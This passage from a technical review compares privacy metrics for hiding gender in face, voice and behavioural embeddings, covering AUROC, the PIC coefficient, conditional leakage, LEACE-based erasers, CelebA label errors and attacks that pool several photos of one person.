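In this example, 40% of the men and 55% of the women smile, so an unsmiling face gets the higher "male" score. There are two cases to add up:

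- The man is unsmiling and the woman is smiling, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. The man gets the higher score.
- Both are smiling or both are unsmiling, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.49. The scores tie, so half of this counts.

The AUROC is therefore 0.33 + 0.245 = 0.575. All of this leakage comes from the correlation between smiling and gender, and an ordinary AUROC can't separate it from anything else a release might reveal.

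Balanced accuracy can also miss the leakage. An attacker who calls every unsmiling person a man reaches a balanced accuracy of 57.5%, but a classifier trained to maximise plain accuracy would always answer "woman" and get 50%. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on where the classifier draws the line between "man" and "woman".

Plain accuracy can miss more information when the majority answer is more common. When PASS had to hide "Young" as well as "Male", the retrained attacker's accuracy on "Young" was 75.2%, exactly the rate of the more common answer, and its NAG was 0%. An attacker could beat that rate only by finding substitutes for which "not young" is the more likely answer. Suppose a release sorted people into two groups of nearly equal size, one 60% young and the other 90% young. The best guess would be "young" for everybody, so the NAG would still be 0%,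 but AUROC would be about 0.70. Chen and colleagues report only accuracy and NAG for these tests, so their results can't rule out this kind of leakage.

Like accuracy, AUROC measures only how well one classifier predicts gender. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the release was independent of gender if the classifier's scores were the true probabilities of "male". The attacker should also reverse the answers when the AUROC is well below 0.5.

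A single average, whether accuracy or AUROC, also does not show how leakage is spread across people. Suppose a protector published 5% of the original CelebA photos and withheld the rest. An attacker could classify gender with 61.4% accuracy overall, almost the same as for PASS. But one person in 20 would have no protection, and the attacker would know which people those were.

The full receiver operating characteristic curve shows this. For every threshold, it plots the share of men the classifier correctly calls men against the share of women it wrongly calls men. In this example, the curve would rise steeply at the start because the attacker could identify about 5% of the men with almost no errors. Khan and colleagues publish such curves for some of their gender classifiers.

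### The privacy gain identity loss coefficient

Research on face recognition often uses another combined score. Terhörst, Damer and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Privacy-enhancement of Face Representations Using Similarity-sensitive Noise Transformations*, proposed a metric that weighs the gain in privacy against the loss in recognition. The 2020 evaluation protocols call it the privacy gain identity loss coefficient, or PIC. Write AE for the attacker's error rate on the private attribute and RE for the recognition error, with a prime for the values after protection:

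PIC = (AE′ − AE)/AE − (RE′ − RE)/RE = AE′/AE − RE′/RE

A positive PIC means that the attacker's error grew by a larger factor than the recognition error did.

PIC divides by the original errors, so it depends heavily on the first classifier's accuracy. Under PASS, the attacker's error on "Male" rose from 1.1% to 38.7%, an increase of 34 times the original error. The table shows how PIC would change if the first classifier had been weaker but the error after protection had been the same.

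| Accuracy on original photos | Increase in error, relative to the original error | NAG after protection |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 34.2 | 4.8% |
| 98.0% | 18.4 | 4.9% |
| 95.0% | 6.7 | 5.3% |
| 90.0% | 2.9 | 6.2% |

A difference of less than one percentage point in the starting accuracy nearly halves the privacy part of PIC but barely changes NAG. PIC would be undefined if the first classifier had made no mistakes.

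A release can also score high on PIC after losing all its useful information, if the privacy term is large enough. PIC was designed for recognition, but its second term can use errors on "Smiling" instead. PASS would then score 34.1. An empty release would raise the error on "Male" to 40.6% and on "Smiling" to 49.2%, and it would score 30.0. MSDA, which kept nearly all the information about smiles but also most of the information about gender, would score only 3.1.

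Face matchers often start with a very low error, which gives the recognition term more weight. If a system with an equal error rate of 0.9% lost all ability to recognise people, its error would rise to 50% and this term would subtract about 55 from the score. The score for an empty release would be clearly negative. Whether PIC is positive or negative for such a release depends on the two starting errors.

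Khan and colleagues' results show how this can reverse a ranking. They applied the same adversarial method to voice embeddings from two networks, ECAPA-TDNN and WavLM. The PIC values follow from their published accuracies and error rates.

| | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy before | 86.1% | 94.8% |
| Gender accuracy after | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Equal error rate before | 0.90% | 4.64% |
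| Equal error rate after | 0.97% | 4.84% |
| PIC | 2.4 | 7.2 |

After protection, the ECAPA-TDNN embeddings revealed less about gender than the WavLM embeddings and allowed more accurate speaker recognition. Yet WavLM's PIC is three times as high, because its embeddings revealed more about gender before protection. This makes sense if PIC is meant to show how much difference the method made, and in the evaluation protocols, Terhörst and colleagues describe it as a measure of the benefit of applying a method. But a protector choosing which embeddings to release needs to know how much they reveal after protection.

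The starting errors, rather than users' needs, also determine how the score weighs privacy against recognition. For ECAPA-TDNN, a one-point rise in recognition error, measured in percentage points, cancels out a rise of about 15 points in the attacker's error. For WavLM, it cancels out a rise of about one point.

When the recognition error is very small, a tiny change in it can dominate the score. Khan and colleagues tested gait recognition on only 53 people. With one network, IVE reduced the equal error rate from 0.62% to 0.12% and gender accuracy from 70.4% to 63.8%. Its PIC was 1.0, mostly because of the half-point drop in recognition error. A method based on HSIC reduced gender accuracy much further, to 58.0%, but the error rate rose to 0.69%, and its PIC was only 0.3.

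### Trade-off curves

Researchers can train a method with several privacy weights and plot one point for each. One axis shows how well an attacker can infer the private attribute, and the other shows how useful the released embeddings are. The points trace a trade-off curve, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how much usefulness to give up for privacy.

For face recognition, Terhörst and colleagues recommend plotting recognition error against the balanced error of the most successful attacker. They suggest at least four kinds of attacker: random forests, support-vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression. The list omits neural networks, which were the strongest attackers in several of the tests described earlier. Khan and colleagues include a neural network among their attackers.

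The protocols also address which data to train the attackers on. The strict version keeps everyone used to train or test the attackers out of the protection method's training data. When there is too little data to divide, the looser version trains the attackers on the same data as the method. This is less reliable because the method may hide the attribute better in photos it was trained on, so an attacker trained on those photos may learn less than it could from new ones.

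Some points on such a plot can be compared without deciding how much usefulness a given gain in suppression is worth. The next table gives results from Khan and colleagues for embeddings of touchscreen behaviour and phone motion. Lower values are better in both middle columns, and the PIC values can again be calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Equal error rate | PIC |
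|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.5% | 12.2% | 0 |
| Protected Attribute Suppression System | 56.9% | 12.3% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial encoder-decoder | 53.4% | 13.0% | 0.21 |
| Method based on HSIC | 52.0% | 35.0% | −1.5 |
| IVE | 55.4% | 44.7% | −2.4 |

The adversarial encoder-decoder is better than IVE at both hiding gender and recognising people, so no sensible weighting of the two could favour IVE. The other three methods each offer a different compromise between privacy and recognition. The Protected Attribute Suppression System barely worsens recognition. Compared with it, the encoder-decoder reduces gender accuracy by another 3.4 points and raises the recognition error rate by 0.8 points. The HSIC method reduces gender accuracy by only 1.5 points more than the encoder-decoder, but raises the error rate by another 22 points. Because the dataset has only 486 people, that 1.5-point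 reduction could easily be due to chance.

The first two methods have similar PIC scores, and the HSIC method scores far worse. Plotting usefulness against leakage adds what a single PIC score leaves out, which is the point where stronger suppression starts to reduce usefulness. The curve also lets a protector choose a requirement, such as the highest acceptable leakage, and find the most useful setting that meets it. For TEMPER's face templates, accepting slightly more gender leakage cut missed matches by more than half.

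A similar comparison can show which useful information a setting preserves. In PASS, the weight μ sets how strongly training rewards information about the whole recording. Chen and colleagues varied μ on the voice recordings, with gender as the private attribute and the spoken digit as the only labelled useful attribute.

| μ | NAG, spoken digit | NAG, speaker's identity | mNAG |
|---|---|---|---|
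| 0 | 97.3% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 6.4% | 27.3% |
| 0.05 | 98.9% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| 0.10 | 97.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| 0.20 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| 0.50 | 91.4% | 48.5% | 52.4% |

mNAG is highest at the default of 0.20. But a company that only needs to recognise digits would do better with 0.01, which preserves the digits almost perfectly and makes the speaker much harder to identify. This setting scores lower because mNAG counts identity as useful.

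The NAG for gender was 0.0% at every setting, so a plot of gender leakage against usefulness would be a flat line. Four fifths of the recordings come from men, and accuracy would stay the same as long as "male" remained the best guess for every release. Leakage may therefore have increased with μ without affecting the NAG, and a plot using AUROC would be more likely to show the increase.

For CelebA, the published comparison has only one point per method. The next table gives the two parts of mNAG separately.

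| Method | NAG for "Male" | Average NAG of the five useful attributes |
|---|---|---|
| ALR | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| PPDAR | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| BDQ | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| MaSS | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| MSDA | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| GAP | 83.0% | 67.1% |
| PASS | 4.9% | 77.7% |

PASS beats GAP on both measures, and MSDA beats MaSS on both. Neither PASS nor MSDA beats the other on both, even though PASS has an mNAG of 72.9% and MSDA has one of 2.3%. PASS is the better choice for a protector who can accept losing about a fifth of the usefulness. If the protector needs to keep at least 90% of the usefulness, the best of these tested settings still leaves 91.6% of the original advantage on gender.

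## What counts as leakage when attributes are correlated

Anyone who knows that a CelebA face is labeled "Wearing Lipstick" can guess that it isn't labeled "Male" and will usually be right. This guess uses only the lipstick label and the fact that lipstick is more common among women. An embedding may reveal more, such as a jaw shape that distinguishes men from women among faces without lipstick. The scores in the previous section combine these two kinds of inference. A protector who lets recipients learn about lipstick can't prevent the first kind, so it helps to measure the second separately.

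### Two routes to the private attribute

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, drew this distinction for a different attack, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses a model trained on such records to infer one missing sensitive value. They found that earlier attacks of this kind revealed no more than imputation, which estimates missing values from the available data without using the model.

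In one test, the attacker picked the 100 patients in a set of Texas hospital records who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records to learn from, 62% of the picks were correct without the model and 64% with full access to its internals. With only 50 records, 24% were correct without the model and 50% with that access. Imputation works only if the attacker knows how the attributes are correlated, and a release can reveal those correlations.

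Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, apply the idea to embeddings and similar representations. A recipient who can predict the useful attribute can also infer whatever follows from it, which they call fundamental leakage. They also prove that, if the labels are never completely certain, any representation that makes the useful attribute easier to predict also makes some other attribute easier to infer, beyond what the useful label reveals, by at least as large a factor. When they used gradient reversal to hide the most exposed attribute in face photos, they could always find another one that leaked.

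Hiding one chosen attribute is easier, and He and colleagues study that case. They separate imputation from conditional leakage, which is what the release reveals about the private attribute among people with the same useful label.

### The imputation ceiling

Let U be the useful attribute and S the private one, each with the values 0 and 1. The strength of their association is

β = P(U = 1 | S = 1) − P(U = 1 | S = 0)

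In the invented population of 1,000 faces, 40% of the men and 55% of the women smile, so β is −0.15. An attacker who knows only U can reach an AUROC of at most

0.5 + |β|/2

This follows from comparing a man and a woman drawn at random. The chance that only the man smiles, minus the chance that only the woman smiles, is β. When both smile or neither does, the attacker has a tie, which counts as half. An attacker who guesses in the right direction therefore has an advantage of |β|/2 over 0.5. For the invented faces the ceiling is 0.575, which matches the earlier result from counting pairs.

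The ceiling varies widely between CelebA attributes:

| Useful attribute | Private attribute | β | Imputation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Male | −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Young | Male | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Wearing lipstick | Male | about −0.80 | about 0.90 |

The first row uses the test-set counts in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020), where 40% of the men and 56% of the women smile. The second uses the label counts from *SwordBench*, and the third comes from He and colleagues. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.789 between lipstick and "Male", which gives a β of about −0.80 by the same conversion.

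If the release reveals nothing about gender beyond the smile, men and women who smile have the same distribution of embeddings as each other, and the same is true of men and women who don't smile. The genders then differ only in the proportion who smile, so an attacker who uses the release can't exceed the ceiling either. An attack that does exceed it therefore proves conditional leakage.

An attack that scores below the ceiling does not rule out extra leakage, because the attacker may have missed the permitted inference while exploiting something else. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) hide "Male" and keep "Smiling" in image features sent over a noisy channel. Their ceiling is the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the smile label, 58.0%. A neural network attacking the protected features reached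 54.8%. They conclude that the features reveal no more about gender than the predicted smile does, but the lower score does not establish this.

An attacker who always answered "not male" would score about 58.0%, so this attacker did worse than guessing. Comparing accuracy with that baseline can't show whether the protection worked, because an attacker using features with no privacy mechanism also scored below it, at 56.9%. In a separate comparison, switching off all the privacy terms in training left the attacker's accuracy unchanged at 55.3%.

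### Measuring only the excess

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues give the attacker the true useful label as well as the embedding. They then compare only people who share that label: smiling men with smiling women, and unsmiling men with unsmiling women. The conditional AUROC is the weighted average

v₁ · AUROC among smiling faces + v₀ · AUROC among unsmiling faces

where each weight is that group's share of all the man–woman pairs being compared. A value of 0.5 means that this attacker learned nothing beyond the smile, although a good average can hide one group in which the attack works.

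Two releases from the invented population show how far the two measures can differ. One contains the exact smile label, and the other contains the three codes described earlier, which keep as much information about smiling as possible without revealing anything about gender.

| Release | Information about smiling kept | AUROC for gender, from the release alone | Conditional AUROC for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
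| Exact smile label | 100% | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| Three codes | 85% | 0.5 | 0.63 |

As described earlier, code C reveals a person's gender to anyone who knows whether that person was smiling. The smile label, by contrast, reveals a little about gender by itself, but nothing new to someone who already knows whether the person was smiling.

### Why an embedding can't pass both tests

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. Linear guardedness, which LEACE guarantees on the data used to fit it, means that every linear score has the same average for men and women. The conditional version requires men and women to have equal averages among smiling faces, and also among unsmiling faces. If smiling and gender are associated, an embedding that meets both requirements can't contain any linear signal about smiling.

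The proof starts with a linear score that meets the conditional requirement. Suppose it averages g₁ for smiling faces of either gender and g₀ for unsmiling ones. Let π₁ be the share of men who smile and π₀ the share of women who do. Then

average for men = g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀)

average for women = g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀)

and the difference between them is β(g₁ − g₀). Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average for smiling and unsmiling faces.

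In the invented population, a score that is 1 for people who are smiling and 0 for everyone else averages 0.40 for men and 0.55 for women. An eraser could close this gap by adding 0.15 to every man's score. Smiling men would then score higher than smiling women, so anyone who knew that a person was smiling could tell their gender from the score.

A second part of the proof covers every kind of classifier. If a release is independent of gender but still informative about smiling, it must reveal something about gender to an attacker who knows whether the person is smiling. This would apply to Obliviator, the conditional autoencoder and PASS even if they worked perfectly. For example, if PASS's substitute photos hid "Male" completely while preserving "Young", an attacker who knew whether the person was young could learn something about gender from them. The Probing Attack doesn't give the attacker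 that label, so it can't measure this leakage.

Choosing uncorrelated attributes avoids the conflict but doesn't rule out conditional leakage. Suppose half of each gender smiles, and a release contains only one bit, which is 1 for smiling men and unsmiling women and 0 for everyone else. The bit alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows whether the person is smiling can infer gender with certainty.

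### What LEACE leaves behind on CelebA

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, each with one useful and one private attribute, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. They used embeddings from four general image networks: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. Before the main experiment they fixed their hypotheses and a list of 100 pairs, then dropped 15 pairs that had too few images of some combination of labels. They used 20% of the people to explore the data and kept the other 8,142, with 161,840 images, for the main tests.

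No person appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers also fitted the eraser and trained the attackers on different people. The table shows the range of average results across the four networks.

| Attack after LEACE | AUROC for the private attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear attacker, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
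| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two kinds of attacker, also given the useful label (conditional AUROC) | 0.860–0.900 |

The first result follows from the LEACE formula and would be the same for any dataset, so it provides no evidence of privacy. The linear attacker did slightly better than chance because the group means are only approximately equal for new people. The neural network predicted the private attribute almost as well as before. Conditional leakage, measured as the distance of the conditional AUROC from 0.5, remained at 91.5% to 97.3% of its original value.

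Most of this leakage occurs because linear erasers are weak against neural networks, not because of the conflict in the proof. The conflict is easier to see with linear attackers. For CLIP, a logistic regression also given the useful label averaged a conditional AUROC of 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 across the third with the strongest associations.

Measuring leakage conditionally hardly changed the result for most of these pairs. The ordinary AUROC exceeded the conditional one by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third, where the average |β| was still only 0.226. For weakly associated attributes, using the conditional score would rarely change which eraser a protector chooses.

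### Who loses the useful information

LEACE makes women's and men's averages equal, which also explains which predictions get worse. Women smile more often in the invented population, so LEACE has to lower their smile scores relative to men's. Smiling women then score closer to unsmiling men, and a linear recipient has more trouble telling them apart. Smiling men and unsmiling women become easier to tell apart, but there are fewer of them.

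He and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group. If smiling and unsmiling faces of the same gender differ by Δ standard deviations, the AUROC for the pairs that become harder to separate is

Φ((1 − |β|)Δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the AUROC within each gender is 0.90. At a |β| of 0.15, the AUROC for smiling women against unsmiling men would fall to 0.86. At 0.68, it would fall to 0.66.

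In the CelebA tests, comparisons between people with different private labels accounted for 76% to 80% of the linear recipients' loss. The formula predicted this part of the loss to within about 0.003 on average, using only the embeddings before erasure, so a protector could estimate it before choosing LEACE. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for recipients who use neural networks, which was 0.0017 or less on these comparisons.

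### Erasing only within groups

LEACE removes the difference between the average embeddings of men and women. He and colleagues' alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the average gender difference among smiling faces and among unsmiling faces. It leaves the part of the overall gender difference that exists only because one gender smiles more.

Suppose each face in the invented population has an embedding of two numbers. The first is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman.

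| Face | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 smiling men | (1, 1) | (1.09, 0.40) | (1, 0.33) |
| 330 smiling women | (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.40) | (1, 0.33) |
| 240 unsmiling men | (0, 1) | (0.09, 0.40) | (0, 0.47) |
| 270 unsmiling women | (0, 0) | (−0.06, 0.40) | (0, 0.47) |

LEACE makes the second number useless but moves information about gender into the first. Men and women both average 0.49 on the first number, so a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way learns nothing about gender. But all four kinds of face have different embeddings, so a neural network could identify the gender of every face.

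After TC-LEACE, smiling men and smiling women have identical embeddings. The second number is now the share of men among faces with that expression, which is exactly what the smile reveals about gender. In real embeddings, however, TC-LEACE equalises only the average embeddings of men and women with the same expression, so a neural network may still find other differences.

To fit TC-LEACE, the protector needs both labels for the same people and enough people in each of the four label combinations. Once fitted, TC-LEACE applies the same formula to every embedding and needs no labels for new people. Eid and colleagues use a separate LEACE projection for each value of the useful attribute, so their system must predict that attribute before choosing a projection.

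On CelebA, TC-LEACE reduced the linear recipients' average AUROC loss on comparisons between people with different private labels from 0.011–0.014 to 0.0044–0.0069. Nearly all the reduction came from the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions from the embedding, while LEACE removes one.

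The researchers' planned utility test, run over all 85 pairs, failed. The p-values for the four networks were between 0.014 and 0.039 before correction for 12 tests, and between 0.056 and 0.109 afterwards. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it on CelebA is exploratory. TC-LEACE did meet the plan's privacy requirement. Its conditional AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's, a small difference when both were close to 0.9.

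### A strongly associated pair

The association was much stronger in the chest X-ray test. The useful attribute was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, and the private one was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. With β at about 0.77, the diagnosis alone gives an attacker an AUROC of 0.886. An attacker without the diagnosis reached only 0.804 on LEACE-erased embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays. Comparing that score with the 0.886 ceiling would have shown no excess leakage, yet the conditional AUROC was 0.771.

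LEACE lowered a linear recipient's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and TC-LEACE by 0.042. The conditional AUROC for the tube was about the same with both, at 0.771 and 0.767. Switching from LEACE to TC-LEACE would have helped a recipient who used a neural network much less, since that recipient's AUROC for pneumothorax fell by 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE.

Both erasers are linear, and neither stops a neural network from recovering the private attribute. He et al. don't offer a nonlinear eraser that works within groups, which a protector would need against the attackers from earlier sections. The CelebA attributes are only stand-ins for sensitive ones, since few people would need to hide high cheekbones or blond hair. The 85 pairs included hiding "Male" while keeping bangs or an open mouth, but not hiding "Male" while keeping "Smiling" or "Young".

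### Hiding the attribute or only the excess

A protector has to decide whether to hide gender altogether or only what the release reveals about it beyond what the permitted attribute already reveals. An argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) supports hiding only the excess. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a man smokes can infer that his risk is higher, but the studies did not violate his privacy. By the same reasoning, knowing that women smile more often in celebrity photos does not violate any particular woman's privacy.

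Even if that argument justifies learning the general pattern, it leaves open whether the protector should reveal the personal detail that someone then combines with it. The man might reasonably object if his doctor told an insurer that he smokes, and a protector who releases a useful attribute discloses something similar. Stadler and colleagues note that someone who agrees to an "attractiveness" prediction may not expect it to give away their gender, and could face discrimination as a result. Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that an inference from population patterns can be a privacy risk if it reveals more about an individual.

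The stronger the association between the permitted attribute and gender, the less protection is possible. Permitting "Smiling" sets the ceiling for gender at 0.58, so hiding only the leakage above that ceiling still gives substantial protection. Permitting lipstick raises it to about 0.90, which leaves little to protect. Permitting several attributes can also raise the ceiling, because an attacker can combine them. The formula from He and colleagues covers only one permitted attribute.

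Hiding gender altogether reduces accuracy by the amount calculated earlier, and when gender and the attribute are strongly associated, the loss can't be small for both genders. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if predictions are independent of gender, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least |β|. For "Young", at least one gender would have an error rate of 12% or more. For lipstick, it would be at least 40%, making the prediction nearly useless for that group.

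Complete hiding also protects people only from attackers who don't learn the useful attribute some other way, for instance by seeing them smile.

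## What the face benchmarks cannot show

The scores in the previous sections measure how often a classifier's predictions match CelebA's labels, averaged over single photos. Some of those labels are unreliable, and people usually share more than one photo. The average can also be low even when some people's gender is still easy to predict, and it doesn't cover other datasets or other kinds of information in the embedding.

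### How reliable the labels are

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photos. It also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset and checked whether CelebA gives both copies the same label. The last column of the table shows how accurately Chen and colleagues' classifier predicted CelebA's labels from the original photos.

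| Label | Two annotators disagreed | CelebA's labels differed between duplicates | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.7% | 3.5% | 94.0% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% | 92.9% |
| Young | 16.9% | 3.7% | 87.9% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% | 82.0% |
| High cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% | 87.6% |

"Male" is one of the most consistent labels, meaning that people who look at the same face usually give the same yes-or-no answer. But the label records an annotator's judgement of a photo, not how the person in it identifies. If the annotator was wrong about someone, the benchmark counts an attacker's correct inference of that person's gender as an error.

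The two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones slightly more often than if each had guessed at random with even odds. Yet a classifier can predict CelebA's labels for high cheekbones quite well, so the original labellers must have followed some rule that the two annotators didn't share. As suggested earlier, that rule was probably based on smiling. PASS's good score on high cheekbones, a hidden useful attribute, may therefore show little more than that it kept information about smiling.

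Comparing duplicates catches careless slips but misses mistakes that the labellers made consistently. In an audit of at least 500 photos for each label (open and closed), about 21% of the mouths that CelebA labels as closed were open, while only 1.6% of the "open" labels were wrong. The overall error rate was therefore above 10%, although the labels on duplicates differed only 3.5% of the time. "Smiling", "Young" and "Attractive" were not in this audit, which covered only attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time.

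Estimates for the whole dataset look worse than the figures for "Male". *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has 40 labels, so an error rate of 1% per label would be enough to produce that result if the errors were independent. *MAAD-Face* (2020) found CelebA's labels to be 85% accurate in a manual check that used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels for each attribute. This gives extra weight to rare "yes" labels, which are often the unreliable ones. In the later audit, 43% of the "yes" labels for "Bald" were wrong, compared with 0.4% of the "no" labels.

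### What wrong labels do to a normalised score

NAG uses the accuracy on original photos as its upper reference, and wrong labels lower that reference. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a classifier that always recognises the trait correctly scores 95%.

Random errors lower the other accuracies too. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the photo shows. A classifier that is right about the trait with probability A then agrees with the label with probability

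A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

The same formula applies to guessing, so both differences in the NAG formula shrink by the factor 1 − 2e and their ratio doesn't change. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, a classifier on original photos 96%, and a classifier on protected photos 80%. With 5% random errors, the classifiers' accuracies become 91.4% and 77.0%, but NAG is 65% either way. But the smaller differences make NAG more sensitive to chance variation. A NAG of 100% means only that protection did no measurable harm. For "Attractive", it would correspond to an accuracy of 82%.

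A classifier can learn consistent labelling mistakes, so they don't cancel out. Correcting the mouth labels in the audit raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%. Four networks trained on the old labels scored about 94% against the old test labels but only 85% to 86% against the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored slightly above 95%. PASS's NAG of 67% for open mouths is measured against the old labels. Using the corrected ones would change both the guessing baseline and the upper reference.

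For "Male", the audit found errors in 4.2% of the "yes" labels and 0.2% of the "no" labels. Someone who always agreed with the auditors would match about 98.2% of CelebA's test labels, slightly less than the classifier's 98.9%. The classifier may have learned a few of the labellers' mistakes, or the audit's sample may have contained an unusually high share of errors. Either way, label errors are far too rare to explain the 30-point gap between PASS and the adversarial methods.

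### Several photos of one person

A random mechanism that leaks very little about gender from one photo can leak much more when an attacker has many photos of the same person. Suppose a population is 60% women and 40% men, and the mechanism replaces each photo with one from either group A or group B of its pool. The replacement comes from group A with 55% probability for a man and 45% for a woman, independently for each photo.

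One released photo carries about 0.005 nats of information about gender. A photo from group A raises the probability of a man from 40% to 45%, so "woman" is still the best guess and NAG is 0%. But each further photo from group A multiplies the odds of a man by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and each photo from group B divides them by the same amount. Once there are three more photos from group A than from group B, "man" becomes the better guess.

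| Photos of the same person | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 400 | 98% |

CelebA has about 20 photos per person. The attacker has to know which releases belong to the same person, but a user account or shared album would show that. Real releases would also be less regular than these. If the mechanism assigned group A to a particular man less than half the time, more photos would make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer.

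PASS draws a new substitute for every photo, and Chen and colleagues classify each substitute separately. Their 61.3% accuracy on "Male" is therefore for a single photo, and they don't test an attacker who combines several substitutes for the same person. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) already combines unprotected photos to get one consistent answer for each person, so trying the same with substitutes is an obvious next step for an attacker.

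Research on hiding identity has considered repeated releases more directly. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) describes an attack on methods that give every face in a group of similar faces the same replacement. If someone uploads a photo to two platforms that group faces differently, an attacker can narrow the candidates to the people in both groups, who may be very few. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) uses repeated face swaps to generate 200 randomised outputs for each of 100 people, and audits how much these reveal about identity. With a similar set of outputs from PASS, researchers could test pooled attacks on gender.

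Reusing the first output prevents an attacker from learning more by resubmitting the same photo. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument for text: with fresh noise each time, an attacker's error shrinks with the square root of the number of releases, but repeating a stored answer reveals nothing new. This only partly solves the problem for faces, because people take new photos. A protector could give each person one permanent substitute, but then the release couldn't show that someone smiled in one photo and not in another. Erasers such as LEACE use no randomness, but an attacker could still pool the edited embeddings of different photos.

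### Averages and individuals

PASS's average attacker accuracy of 61.3% doesn't show whether the attacker has a slight advantage with many people or near certainty about a few, as in the earlier example of publishing 5% of the photos. Reporting accuracy separately for men and women would help a little. The same 61.3% could mean the attacker is right about 95% of the women and 12% of the men, or 70% of the women and 49% of the men. The first attacker nearly always gives the majority answer, while the second has learned considerably more about gender. A worst-group report would go further by identifying combinations of traits, such as older men with beards, for which the attacker does unusually well.

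A per-person report would show how often the attacker is right about each individual, but with only 20 photos per person, many people would look exposed or safe by chance. PASS has an advantage here because it calculates the probability of every substitute, so the protector can work out an attacker's expected success for each photo without drawing thousands of samples.

*Privacy Blur* (2025) defines privacy in terms of individual people, treating each person as a distribution of possible photos taken from different angles and in different light. The definition requires everyone's protected photos to be indistinguishable from those of at least N other people. Hiding gender would also require those other people to include both men and women in suitable proportions.

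When many groups are compared, the worst one will look bad partly by chance. *Picture the Epsilon* therefore splits each person's outputs in half, using one half to choose 50 pairs of people and the other to test them. It describes the result as a stress test, which can show that leakage exists but not how common it is. It also keeps outputs in which software finds no face, because these failures may depend on who the person is.

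### Other datasets and other encoders

A transformation that hides gender perfectly in one population can leak it in another. The three-code release described earlier reveals nothing about gender when 40% of men and 55% of women smile, but its rule relies on those rates. If the protector applies the same rule to a population in which half of each gender smiles, code A goes to 50% of the men and 36% of the women, and an attacker can reach a balanced accuracy of 57%.

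Chen and colleagues train and test PASS on CelebA but don't test the trained system on any other face dataset. Their earlier tests of MaSS on Adience don't show whether it works on a new dataset either, because they also trained it on Adience. TEMPER did hide gender in datasets it hadn't been trained on.

George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, measured transfer for identity instead of gender. Their method averages the embeddings of each person in a training set, finds the directions in which these averages vary most, and removes those directions. For CLIP, it removes 192 of 512 dimensions. The researchers then trained a linear attacker to recognise whether two embeddings belong to the same person and tested it on 80 new people. The table gives the true match rate for CLIP at a target false match rate of 0.01%. A lower true match rate means better protection.

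| Test dataset | Attacker's training photos per person | No protection | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1 | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| CelebA | 16 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| VGGFace2 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 13.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 16 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

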